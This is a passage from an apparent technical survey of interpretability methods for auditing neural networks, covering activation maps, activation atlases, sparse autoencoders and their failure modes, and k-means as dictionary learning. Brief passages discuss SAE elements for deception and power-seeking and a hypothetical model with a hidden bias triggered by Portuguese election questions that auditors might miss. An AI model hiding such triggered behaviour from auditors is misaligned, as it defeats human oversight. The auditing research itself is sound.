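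Mapping activations to two dimensions can lose far more. Suppose a model represents ten independent yes-or-no properties, and each one that is present adds 1 to the activation along a direction perpendicular to the others. There are 1,024 combinations, and each has ten nearest neighbours that differ from it in one property. All ten are closer to it than to one another. On a flat map, a point can have at most five such neighbours. If it had six, two of them would be separated by an angle of 60 degrees or less, measured at the central point, and the farther of those two would be at least as close to the other as to the central point. The map must therefore misplace at least five of the ten neighbours of every combination.

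Flattening can tear the data, so that neighbouring activations are no longer neighbours on the map, or fold it, so that activations that were not neighbours become neighbours. Ubukata and colleagues measure tearing with continuity and folding with trustworthiness. Each score falls as the error it measures increases.

The grid of a self-organizing map can bend back and forth through the data, so that activations close together in the data end up far apart on the grid. *A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps* (2020) describes the topographic product, a measure that can reveal such bends and indicate whether the grid has a suitable number of dimensions.

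Tearing can make one property look like many. If a map groups sentences by subject, the French sentences may form a small patch within each subject's region. An auditor would see dozens of French patches, even though a single direction in the original activations might distinguish French from English.

*How Language Models Make Analogies* (2026) maps the neurons in each layer by whether they respond mainly to language, to topic or to an abstract pattern. The arrangement forms a cylinder, which the paper cuts open and flattens. Neurons at the top and bottom edges therefore look farthest apart, although both edges contain the same mixture of language and topic. The map's caption explains the cut, but the paper does not disclose how it computed the layout. A t-SNE or UMAP plot does not mark where it has separated neighboring points.

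### The Activation Atlas

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the image classifier InceptionV1 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. They ran a million photographs through the network, recorded one activation from a random position in each, and used UMAP to lay these out in two dimensions. They then divided the layout into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated an image to represent each average. In the resulting sheet of small pictures, animal heads fill one corner, with fur, legs and bare ground below them, and the ground gradually turns into beaches and water.

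The researchers made a different plot to see how the network distinguishes two similar categories. An activation's horizontal position showed how much more it supported one category than the other, and t-SNE placed similar activations at similar heights. In the plot for snorkels and scuba divers, a round, shiny metal object appeared on the scuba side. The network associated it strongly with steam locomotives and seemed to use the same response to recognise air tanks. In the plot for grey whales and great white sharks, the shark side contained a pattern that the network also associated with baseballs, whose red stitching looks somewhat like a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

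Carter and colleagues then tested whether these associations affected the network's answers. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the answer to great white shark, and a larger baseball changed it to baseball. They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The answer changed to the intended category in about two in five photographs, or one in two when they chose the best corner and size for the patch. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the effect did not come merely from covering part of the picture.

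The patches are good evidence that the network relied on these associations, but weaker evidence that two-dimensional layouts help find them, because the horizontal axis was an estimate of each activation's effect on the answer, not a product of t-SNE. A list ranked by that estimate might have exposed the baseball too. The researchers also chose which categories to compare, and they report that some comparisons showed no such patches.

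The grid adds further distortion. Activations in one cell are close on the map but may not be close in the original space, so their average may resemble nothing the network computes. K-means centroids are less prone to this problem, but Carter and colleagues found the resulting images less interpretable, though this was a subjective judgement. They also warn that atlases of two slightly different models are not comparable, so an auditor cannot look for changes by overlaying the atlases of a fine-tuned model and the original. Exemplar Partitioning allows this kind of comparison because its exemplars are fixed.

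### Maps of known concepts and of neurons

D'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, used maps to look for concepts that already had labels. One network predicted from painters' biographies whether a major museum displayed their work. For each layer, d'Aquin trained a map of 15 by 15 units and counted how often each unit was the best match, first for all painters and then for a subset, such as French painters. The score for a subset is its relative entropy, Σ P · log(P/Q), where P is a unit's share of the subset and Q its share of all painters. For the two categories that the network had to predict, the score rose from layer to layer towards the output, as expected. Painters from Florence also scored relatively high in the last layer, which could reflect a bias.

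However, small subsets inflate this score. There were 151 French painters and 225 units, so at least 74 units had to contain none of them. If the full data set filled the units evenly, 151 painters picked at random would score about 0.8 on average. The highest score for the two predicted categories was 0.52. For a fair comparison between concepts of different sizes, each should be compared with random subsets of its own size. An open-ended audit also needs a way to search for unknown concepts, which D'Aquin leaves to future work.

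In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) mapped neurons instead of activations. They placed neurons close together if they responded similarly to groups of inputs, then coloured the map by each group's average response. They tried 11 layout methods. The self-organizing map split neurons that were active together into several regions, while t-SNE left gaps that made the most active region look larger than it was. The best results came from UMAP followed by a step that spread the neurons out evenly.

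In one test, Krug and colleagues relabelled 90% of the T-shirts in a test set as trousers. The map for the "trousers" that the network seemed to misclassify looked like the map for correctly classified T-shirts, which exposed the false labels. In another test, an image network's maps differed more between racial categories of faces than between random groups. That comparison used an early layer, where the differences may partly reflect skin colour or lighting. The researchers also caution that an application built on the network is not necessarily biased.

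### Maps of SAE dictionaries

Researchers also use two-dimensional maps to organise the elements of an SAE's dictionary, for example by mapping the elements' directions. In a dictionary for a one-layer language model, UMAP placed together several elements that respond to base64, a way of writing data as text.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, mapped descriptions of the elements instead. They took 36,864 elements from an SAE trained on the small language model SmolLM2 and had another model, GPT5-mini, describe each one from the 16 texts that activated it most. They converted the descriptions to vectors and applied a hierarchical version of UMAP, which first shows a small set of landmark elements and lets the user expand the area around each. One of the groups they found was for punctuation and contained a rarer element for dashes and list markers.

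A map built from a model's descriptions also reflects that model's mistakes. The prompt marked the relevant token in each text with double angle brackets, and some descriptions mention the brackets as if they were part of the pattern. One group on the map includes "placeholder markers" of this kind, so the labelling procedure may have created part of that group. Marcílio-Jr and Eler also suggest that isolated points may be rare concepts. These points have unusual descriptions, but the elements they represent may still be active quite often.

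### Following a lead on a language model

Few researchers have used these maps to search language models for unexpected structure, even in 2025 and 2026. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) is one of the rare papers to train a self-organizing map on a language model's activations, but it studies the refusal of harmful requests, a behaviour known in advance. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) used UMAP to compare a model's activations on text in which it reflects on its own reasoning with those on other text. The two sets separated gradually and more clearly in deeper layers, but the researchers already knew which texts belonged to which set.

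The clearest unexpected finding comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied a language model with only 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For each token, they measured how changes to each head's weights would affect the model's prediction of that token. They then applied UMAP to 260,000 of these 16-number vectors, rather than to activations. Most of the points formed a long, thin body, with a protruding fin made up of spaces and other blank characters that followed more blank characters. Tokens farther out on the fin tended to have more blanks before them, which suggests that the model had learned to count blanks.

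To rule out an artefact, Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours that UMAP considers from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that did not appear at every setting. They also checked the 16 original numbers and found that their averages changed as the count of preceding blanks rose. The fin appeared in all four versions of the model, each trained from a different seed, although it developed differently in some.

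Principal component analysis, a simpler projection, would not have revealed the fin. The first three components explained 98.4% of the variance, but when plotted, the fin's tokens sat in a dense clump among the others. The fin was visible with UMAP because its layout is based on which points are neighbours.

The finding is still preliminary, because Wang and colleagues do not know how the model counts and suspect that the fin is prominent partly because of how their tokenizer splits spaces. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extended the approach to models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found between 241 and 510 clusters in each. It tested whether clusters from the smallest model persisted in the larger ones by using distances between the original vectors, which the flattening had not distorted.

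## Sparse dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

Clusters and maps give each activation a single place, so grouping the dog and bank sentences by subject lost the information about their language. Sparse dictionary learning can represent both subject and language, because it writes each activation as a weighted sum of dictionary elements. Suppose the elements are (1, 0, 0) for dogs, (0, 1, 0) for banks and (0, 0, 1) for French. The activation for "Le chien dort" is 4 times the dog element plus 3 times the French element. The list of amounts, (4, 0, 3), is called the activation's code.

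In general,

x ≈ Wz + b, with every zᵢ ≥ 0 and most of them zero

Here x is the activation, the columns of W are the dictionary elements, z is the code, and b is an offset shared by all activations. W usually has far more columns than x has numbers, so that it can hold the overlapping directions that superposition predicts. (K-means is the special case in which one entry of each code is 1 and the rest are 0.) Learning looks for the W, b and codes that minimise the average of

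L = ‖x − (Wz + b)‖² + 2λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries. Dorrell's *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (2026) uses this form and requires every dictionary element to have length one. Without that requirement, making the elements ten times longer and the codes ten times smaller would give the same reconstruction with a tenth of the penalty. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by multiplying each zᵢ in the penalty by the length of its element. Dorrell shows that the two versions have the same solutions up to scaling.

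### One activation encoded by hand

Take a dictionary of three elements in the plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with b = 0 and λ = 0.5. Many codes can represent the activation (3, 4):

| Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0, 4.5) | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The last code is optimal. The penalty favours one well-aligned element over two, but it also shrinks the amount from 5 to 4.5, so the reconstruction is slightly too short.

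Classical sparse coding finds this code by searching. A typical algorithm starts with a code of all zeros, adjusts it a little to reduce the error, subtracts a small amount from every entry, sets negative entries to zero, and repeats these steps until the code barely changes. It must run a new search for every activation.

An SAE replaces the search with an encoder, which computes the whole code in one pass:

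z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the encoder together with the dictionary, which is also called the decoder. For the three elements above, one possible encoder computes x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, x₂ − 1.5x₁ − 0.5 and 1.5x₁ + 1.125x₂ − 4.5. At (3, 4), these are −1.5, −1 and 4.5, so ReLU gives the code (0, 0, 4.5), the same code the search would find. The encoder also finds the best codes for (3, 0) and (0, 4), which use only the first element and only the second, respectively.

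The encoder fails at (1.5, 2), which points the same way as (3, 4) but is half as long. Sparse coding would give (0, 0, 2), but all three of the encoder's sums are zero or less, so its code is all zeros. Different weights would not help, because (1.5, 2) lies halfway between (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the third sum there is the average of its values at those two points. If the third element is inactive at both, it must also be inactive at (1.5, 2). An SAE can therefore miss a weak instance of something its dictionary contains. Researchers mostly accept this because the single pass is fast enough for billions of activations, though some SAE designs bring back a short search.

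### Variants of the code

SAE designs differ mainly in the rule that determines which entries of the code stay above zero. Suppose the encoder's sums for five elements are 6, 5, 4, 0.5 and −2 for activation P, and 3, 1, 0.2, −1 and −3 for activation Q.

| Method | Code for P | Code for Q |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (6, 5, 4, 0.5, 0) | (3, 1, 0.2, 0, 0) |
| TopK, k = 2 | (6, 5, 0, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
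| BatchTopK, k = 2 | (6, 5, 4, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 2, 2, 5, 0.4, 1 | (6, 5, 0, 0.5, 0) | (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

ReLU alone leaves weak positive entries in place, so the L1 penalty must push them below zero during training, which also shrinks the strong entries. TopK keeps the k largest entries and needs no L1 penalty, but it uses the same number of elements for a simple activation as for a complicated one. BatchTopK keeps an average of k entries per activation across a batch, so P gets three elements and Q gets one. JumpReLU uses a learned threshold for each element and leaves entries above it at full size. Its training penalty counts the active entries instead of adding up their sizes.

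A Matryoshka SAE changes the loss to measure how well parts of the code rebuild the activation on their own. For P, for example, training scores both (6, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (6, 5, 4, 0, 0). In the original design, the parts come from nested portions of the dictionary, so the first portion has to rebuild the activation without the rest and tends to learn general elements. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) writes the parts as TopK codes with different values of k.

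Tang and colleagues compared these designs on artificial activations built from 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions, with about ten present at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine above 0.95 with that of some learned element. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs each recovered about 84% or 85% of the features. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none, and the best cosine for each feature averaged 0.21 for ReLU and 0.24 for JumpReLU. With 16,000 elements, a dictionary of random directions would average about 0.15.

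That result probably understates how well ReLU and JumpReLU perform. The score used the encoder's directions, which can differ from the dictionary's. In the hand-worked example, the first element is (1, 0) but its encoder weights are (1, −1), a cosine of 0.71, and the code is still right. On real language models, the ranking of SAE types depends on the measure. Shi and colleagues review SAEBench, which compared more than 200 SAEs. Among the largest SAEs, a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK led on five of eight measures, but a later audit advised against using two of the eight.

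### Dictionaries with millions of elements

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million elements. On average, fewer than 300 elements were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The same team had previously shown that the method worked only on a one-layer language model.

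To check labels, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well an element's label matched texts on which the element was active, from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (a clean match for the highlighted words). They examined four elements closely, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for transit infrastructure, which responded to tunnels and rail bottlenecks as well as bridges. These elements also responded to relevant images, although the SAEs had learned from text alone. The team had picked the four because they were easy to interpret, so their high ratings are weak evidence about a typical element.

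The loss fell steadily as the researchers used more computation, roughly following a power law, and the best number of elements grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. But in a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the elements in the smallest dictionary never became active, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. An eightfold increase in dictionary size, from 4 million elements to 34 million, therefore yielded only about four times as many active elements.

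The researchers found elements related to deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code, and altering these elements could change the model's output. They warned against reading much into the existence of such elements, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself. An auditor can use a "deception" element as a starting point for further investigation.

Many later studies have used much smaller dictionaries. For one experiment, Tang and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 elements on about 120 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved substantially away from breaking models into components and towards work more immediately useful for safety.

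### Absorption and splitting

Some odd results from SAEs come from the objective and would remain even if training were perfect. Suppose that words beginning with S share the direction (1, 0) and that the word "short" adds another direction, (0, 1). Most S-words sit at (1, 0), and "short" sits at (1, 1). A person would probably choose (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the dictionary, which makes the code for "short" (1, 1), whose entries sum to 2. If the second element is (0.71, 0.71) instead, the code is (0, 1.41), which gives the same reconstruction with a sum of 1.41.

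The L1 penalty therefore favours a dictionary in which the "begins with S" element is active on other S-words but not on "short". This is called absorption, because the specific element for "short" now also encodes that the word begins with S. An auditor who monitored a general "deception" element could miss a common kind of deception that had its own element. TopK has no L1 penalty but creates a similar pressure, because representing "short" with one element instead of two frees one of the k active elements to represent something else.

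In splitting, specific elements replace the general one entirely. A small dictionary may have one element for base64, while a larger one has separate elements for base64 digits, base64 letters and base64-encoded ASCII text. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which the general element comes to mean "none of the specific cases".

Dorrell shows that no element of an optimal dictionary can be active only when another element is. If a dictionary had a "dog" element that was active for every dog, adding a "labrador" element would break this rule, so an optimal dictionary has to divide the concepts differently. A model could represent dogs and labradors as a hierarchy, and a dictionary trained on its activations would still show separate categories. The absence of a general element is therefore no evidence that the model lacks the general concept.

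The derivation assumes ideal codes and ignores the limits of an encoder, so Dorrell also tested a standard SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early language model. None of the about 14 million pairs among 3,700 frequently active elements broke the rule on the kind of web text used in training. English Wikipedia produced no violations either, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One element that picked out French loan words in English was active almost everywhere in French text, including every time a grammatical element for "as" or "like" was active. Another, which responded to islands and beaches in web text, responded to nested indentation in code. Labels based on one kind of text can be wrong for another, so they may mislead an auditor who downloads a dictionary and applies it to unusual prompts.

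Larger dictionaries make these problems worse. Shi and colleagues report that in SAEBench, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 elements to 65,000 improved reconstruction and automatic labels for every design but increased absorption for all except Matryoshka.

In theory, splitting can continue as long as any activation needs two elements, because a single new element pointing straight at that activation would lower the sparsity penalty, as (0.6, 0.8) did for (3, 4). Dorrell shows that, with enough elements, the optimal dictionary has a separate one for every direction in which the data lie, measured from the offset b. When the data formed a flat cross, a dictionary of 30 elements used only four, one for each arm. Real activations point in vastly more directions, so the size of a dictionary is a choice about detail, much like k in k-means, and not an estimate of how many features the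 model has.

### One property as two opposite elements

Codes cannot be negative, so a property that varies both ways around a typical value needs two elements pointing in opposite directions. Dorrell solved this case exactly for data along a single line. If more than half the data have the lowest value, one element is enough. Otherwise the best dictionary uses two opposite elements, and adding more does not help, even if some of the data form a cluster far from the rest.

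This agrees with earlier findings on SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Elements active on 10% to 50% of the data came in opposite pairs, which disappeared when the researchers allowed negative codes. An auditor who reads each element separately might count one property as two.

### Hedging

Absorption happens when a dictionary has enough elements to specialise, while hedging happens when it has too few and merges features that tend to occur together. Suppose a dictionary has only one element available for dogs. Dogs have the direction (1, 0), labradors add (0, 1), and half of the dogs in the text are labradors. Most of the text mentions no dogs and is at (0, 0), which keeps the offset b near zero.

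If that element is (1, 0), it reconstructs other dogs perfectly but misses the labrador part of every labrador, so the average squared error over the dogs is 0.5. Tilting the element to about (0.85, 0.53) reduces the average to 0.19. A poodle at (1, 0) then gets the code 0.85 and is reconstructed as (0.72, 0.45), which includes some of the labrador part.

Here the tilt comes from the reconstruction error alone, not the sparsity penalty. Dorrell proves a more general version. If labradors never occur without dogs, an optimal dictionary with a "dog" element but no "labrador" element must mix the labrador direction into "dog", even if the two directions are perpendicular. A missing feature does less harm if it varies as widely when the dictionary's elements are inactive as when they are active. For instance, a dictionary could lack a "French" element without distorting "dog" if French were equally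 common in texts with and without dogs.

Both the number of active elements and the size of the dictionary matter. Shi and colleagues cite work in which too few active elements mixed correlated features, while too many allowed other meaningless mixtures. Adding a "labrador" element would prevent hedging in the example but make absorption possible. An auditor could compare dictionaries of several sizes, since a concept blurred in a small one may be absorbed in a large one.

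### Dead elements and misleadingly low losses

A dead element is never active on any text in a large sample. Tang and colleagues give an example with two true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), that occur one at a time. The dictionary's first element is active for both and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), while its second element is dead. The total error is 1, though a correct dictionary would reduce it to zero. No small change to the encoder or the decoder reduces the error while the same elements stay active, so training can stop there. The paper proves that such stopping points are common.

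One remedy is resampling, which restarts dead elements in directions that the SAE reconstructs badly. On Llama 3.1 8B, Tang and colleagues reached a lower final loss by resampling after 5,000 training steps. Some dead elements are not training failures. The 26 unused elements in Dorrell's cross, for example, had nothing left to represent. That explanation seems unlikely for the 65% of elements that were dead in the largest Claude dictionary, since theory predicts that rich data would keep splitting. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead elements.

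A dictionary can also have a low loss without recovering the true features. When there are more elements than true features, many dictionaries can reconstruct the data equally well, and Tang and colleagues found one with almost no error whose elements matched none of the four true directions. They propose tying some elements to known directions. On their artificial data, this let a TopK SAE recover 87.6% of the features they had not supplied, up from 84.9%. In a real model, identifying directions to supply takes labelled examples, so the method helps least with problems nobody has thought of.

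### Whether neurons make dictionaries unnecessary

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued for dictionary learning because some neurons respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. One well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

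Such mixed neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem. Shi and colleagues point out that they also appear when feature directions are perpendicular but not aligned with the neurons. For example, features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) do not overlap, yet each of the two neurons responds to both. Two dictionary elements would be enough to separate the two features.

Cammarata disputes the original observations. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after the network was retrained with later architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size. Across versions that differed 300-fold in size, neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as all cars, instead of combining unrelated things. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that expanded from one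 original meaning. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the model's output as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and the author of the fourth Gospel (John the Evangelist), and in both cases it adds the name "John" to the output. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

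Two other studies support using neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons were as sparse a set of units as SAE elements, and used them to trace how a model produces its answers. Tigges and colleagues wrote descriptions of neurons that let another model predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the alternative passages were random text. In a harder test, they switched neurons off and substituted activity simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They concede that some neurons have unrelated functions.

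The share of readable neurons is still uncertain. One estimate is that about 90% of neurons have one main job, but Cammarata acknowledges that this figure depends on how many weak responses are counted and what counts as one job. inneratom-ai has announced a test of the figure but has not yet published it. Its first study found a separate problem in two models that route each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. The neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens, and sorting the same tokens with k-means made them look almost as selective. The study did not test whether this applies to the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

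These findings apply less to the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries than to dictionaries for a layer of neurons, because the Claude dictionaries describe the activation passed from layer to layer, where superposition probably remains. An auditor who works with neurons avoids the errors that a dictionary's objective introduces, but may have far more to examine. By inneratom-ai's measure, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token across all its layers to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The Claude dictionaries used fewer than 300 elements per token, but they covered only one layer and could leave up to 35% of its variance unexplained.

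## One group per activation or a sum of directions

K-means and SAEs both minimise squared reconstruction error, but they differ in the codes they allow. This difference determines how many units an auditor has to read and whether each unit stands for one property or a combination of several.

### K-means as a dictionary with one active element

Leave out the offset b and the sparsity penalty. Dictionary learning then chooses a dictionary W, and a code zᵢ for each activation xᵢ, to minimise

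Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − Wzᵢ‖²

Now allow each code only one non-zero entry, and fix that entry at 1. If it is in position c(i), then Wzᵢ is simply column c(i) of W. Writing that column as μ₍c(i)₎ gives

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍c(i)₎‖²

which is J, the quantity k-means minimises. Both steps of Lloyd's algorithm follow. With the dictionary fixed, the best code picks the nearest column. With the codes fixed, the best column is the mean of the activations that use it.

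An SAE encoder can even carry out the k-means assignment. The squared distance to a centroid expands to

‖x − μ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2(μ·x − ½‖μ‖²)

The centroid nearest to x has the largest μ·x − ½‖μ‖², because the ‖x‖² term in the squared distance is the same for every centroid. This expression is a weighted sum of x's coordinates plus a constant. In the earlier six-point example, the final centroids were (1, 1) and (7, 4), so the sums are x₁ + x₂ − 1 and 7x₁ + 4x₂ − 32.5. At point C, (3, 0), they equal 2 and −11.5, so C belongs to the first cluster. A TopK SAE with k = 1 and these encoder weights and biases would assign every point to the same cluster as k-means, but its code would contain the larger sum where the k-means code has a 1.

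When the amount can vary, one element can group activations that point the same way but differ in length. For example, the single element (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs both (3, 4) and (6, 8) exactly, with amounts 5 and 10. A single k-means centroid would represent both as (4.5, 6), for a total squared error of 12.5. But if the two activations came from separate groups, k-means with a second centroid could tell them apart, while the SAE would give them the same element. This difference disappears when every activation has length one.

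Other methods solve the same problem under other constraints. According to *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), principal component analysis (PCA) requires perpendicular dictionary elements but lets all of them be active, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) forbids negative numbers in both the codes and the dictionary. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) reports that k-means has the sparsest codes, PCA reconstructs best, and NMF falls between them on both measures. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends the scheme to models trained on labelled concepts, which also produce non-negative codes over a set of directions.

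Some researchers use sparse dictionary learning as a form of clustering. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses an SAE to group sentences from models' written reasoning. The dictionary has only 5 to 50 elements, one for each kind of reasoning step the researchers expect, and k limits how many kinds a single sentence can combine.

### K-SVD

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, turned the equivalence into an algorithm that extends k-means to several active elements. It works as follows:

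1. With the dictionary fixed, find a code for each data point with at most T non-zero entries.
2. Pick one element and take only the data points that use it. Subtract what their other elements contribute.
3. Replace the element with the direction that best fits the remainders, and update its amounts at the same time. A singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, gives both.
4. Do the same for every other element, then return to step 1.

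Suppose three activations, (3, 4), (6, 8) and (8, 4), use the element being updated. The third also uses 5 units of another element, (1, 0), and subtracting those leaves (3, 4). All three remainders point in the direction (0.6, 0.8), so this becomes the new element, and the activations use 5, 10 and 5 units of it.

With T = 1 there is nothing to subtract, and step 3 finds the best line through the origin for each group. If the amounts must also equal 1, the best replacement is the group's mean, and K-SVD becomes k-means.

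K-SVD's error can never rise if step 1 finds the best codes, but finding them is intractable in general, so in practice the algorithm uses approximations. It can also settle on a poor dictionary, as k-means can settle on a poor division. Aharon and colleagues therefore replaced rarely used elements with the data point that the dictionary represented worst, much as SAE researchers now resample dead elements. They also updated the amounts along with each element. When they instead updated all elements from the same old amounts, the algorithm typically needed more than four times as many iterations and ended with a worse solution.

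### Groups with their own axes

*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) describes k-means as an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a cluster and whose decoder outputs that cluster's centroid. An SAE extends this in two ways. First, it can have far more regions than elements, because each set of active elements defines its own region. A TopK SAE with 19 elements, three of them active, has up to 969 regions. Second, the reconstruction can vary within a region, whereas k-means gives every member of a cluster the same reconstruction.

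The paper then compares SAEs with a more general autoencoder that can fit each region separately. For any given regions, the most accurate version reconstructs an activation as its region's mean plus its position along the few directions in which that region's activations vary most. The best number of directions to use is the number of directions along which the variance exceeds the sparsity penalty.

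An SAE is a restricted case of this autoencoder, so it can't reconstruct activations more accurately with the same regions and the same number of axes. It is usually less accurate because its regions share one dictionary. With one active element, for example, every reconstruction lies on a line through the offset b. Three elongated groups scattered across a plane would each need their own line, and those lines would rarely all pass through one point.

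Budd and colleagues illustrated the ranking with 100 points in the plane, drawn from three clusters. TopK SAEs consistently had lower error than k-means but higher error than k-means with one added axis per cluster. The test is tiny, and the second comparison mostly confirms what the theorem implies.

The extra accuracy makes the codes harder to interpret. When every region has its own axes, the first number in one region's code is unrelated to the first number in another's. An SAE element has the same meaning wherever it is active, at least in principle, so an auditor can label it once and look for it across all texts.

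### Ten colours, five languages and four grammatical roles

Suppose activations at colour words record three properties: one of ten colours, one of five languages and one of four grammatical roles. If every combination occurs, k-means needs 10 × 5 × 4 = 200 clusters to represent them all exactly. A dictionary needs only 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 elements, with three active at a time. Adding a fourth property with six values would raise the number of clusters to 1,200 and the number of elements to 25.

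With fewer clusters, k-means captures the strongest property first. Suppose all 19 directions are perpendicular and colour has strength 4, language 2 and role 1. A property with n equally common values and strength a contributes a²(1 − 1/n) to the variance, so colour contributes 14.4, language 3.2 and role 0.75.

| Units | Active per activation | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clusters, one per colour | 1 | 78% |
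| 50 clusters, one per colour and language | 1 | 96% |
| 200 clusters, one per combination | 1 | 100% |
| 19 dictionary elements | 3 | 100% |

The 50 clusters reach 96% without recording anything about grammatical role. Even the full set of 200 has no single cluster for French, so an auditor would have to notice what its 40 clusters of French words have in common.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses colour, language and role to explain the same limitation in its method, and also reports a small test on Gemma-2-2B. The prompts contained a number and two colours, as in "40 (blue) red", and the activations came from the last token. A coarse threshold produced three regions, one for each final colour, and a finer threshold produced six, one for each ordered pair of colours. No setting isolated the colour in brackets. When yellow appeared only in brackets,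 it never had its own region, but at the finer threshold it split the regions for red and blue.

The data still contained the bracketed colour, since with three regions the second-nearest region always matched it. An auditor who keeps the distances to all regions therefore has information that the single label leaves out, although adding those distances doesn't reconstruct the activation as adding the parts of a code does.

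Something similar happens without such artificial prompts. In *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering*, the study of Qwen2.5-7B, each cluster for "in" combines the word with a setting, such as medical text. The study could still combine clusters across neighbouring tokens. For example, it searched for a token in the "was/were" cluster, followed by one in a cluster of verbs about inaugurating things, then one in a cluster for "in", and the matching passages fitted the pattern.

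The dictionary's advantage depends on its size. If it had room for 200 elements, splitting would give each combination its own element, because one element with an amount of √(16 + 4 + 1), or about 4.6, has a smaller L1 penalty than three elements with amounts of 4, 2 and 1, which total 7. The SAE would then have the same 200 groups as k-means.

### When only a few combinations occur

Clusters work better when the properties are not independent. Suppose only six of the 200 combinations ever appear in the text an auditor is studying. Six clusters then represent the activations exactly, and each has a simple description, such as "red, French, adjective". An auditor who applies the general dictionary of 19 elements sees three active elements for each activation, but the dictionary does not show that the other 194 combinations are missing.

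To find that out, the auditor would have to count which elements are active together. This is manageable with 19 elements, which form 969 sets of three, but a dictionary of 16,384 elements has about 134 million pairs. Training a new SAE on the narrow text might help, because its penalty would favour using one element for each combination, but the auditor would first need a reason to choose that text.

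The choice between clustering and dictionary learning matters for behaviours with a compound trigger. Suppose a model gives biased answers only when a question is about elections and is in Portuguese. The dictionary elements for elections and for Portuguese would both look ordinary, because each would be active in many harmless texts. A cluster for Portuguese questions about elections would gather the relevant texts. K-means would create this cluster only if the activations for these questions were distinct enough at the chosen k, and the auditor would still have to recognise that the answers were biased.

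### Explained variance on real activations

SAEs reconstruct activations well, which may be because activations are sums of features or merely because the data fall into groups. An informal experiment posted on a research forum tested this by using k-means to reconstruct activations. If clusters did equally well, grouping alone could explain the SAEs' success.

The experiment used two layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activations have 512 numbers. It compared existing SAEs that had about 4,000 or 16,000 elements with k-means using the same number of clusters. K-means explained 72% to 87% of the variance with one active unit per token. The SAEs often exceeded 90%, but had many more active elements. Using the centroids as the dictionary of an SAE with one active element did slightly better than plain k-means, as one would expect, because the SAE can vary how much of the centroid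 it uses.

These are corrected figures. The first version of the post reported that k-means explained as much as 90% of the variance, a level matched only by SAEs with more than 100 active elements. Readers had trouble reproducing this and found errors in the calculation. The author had forgotten to subtract the mean when computing the total variance, which made little difference. The larger error was using different definitions of explained variance for k-means and SAEs.

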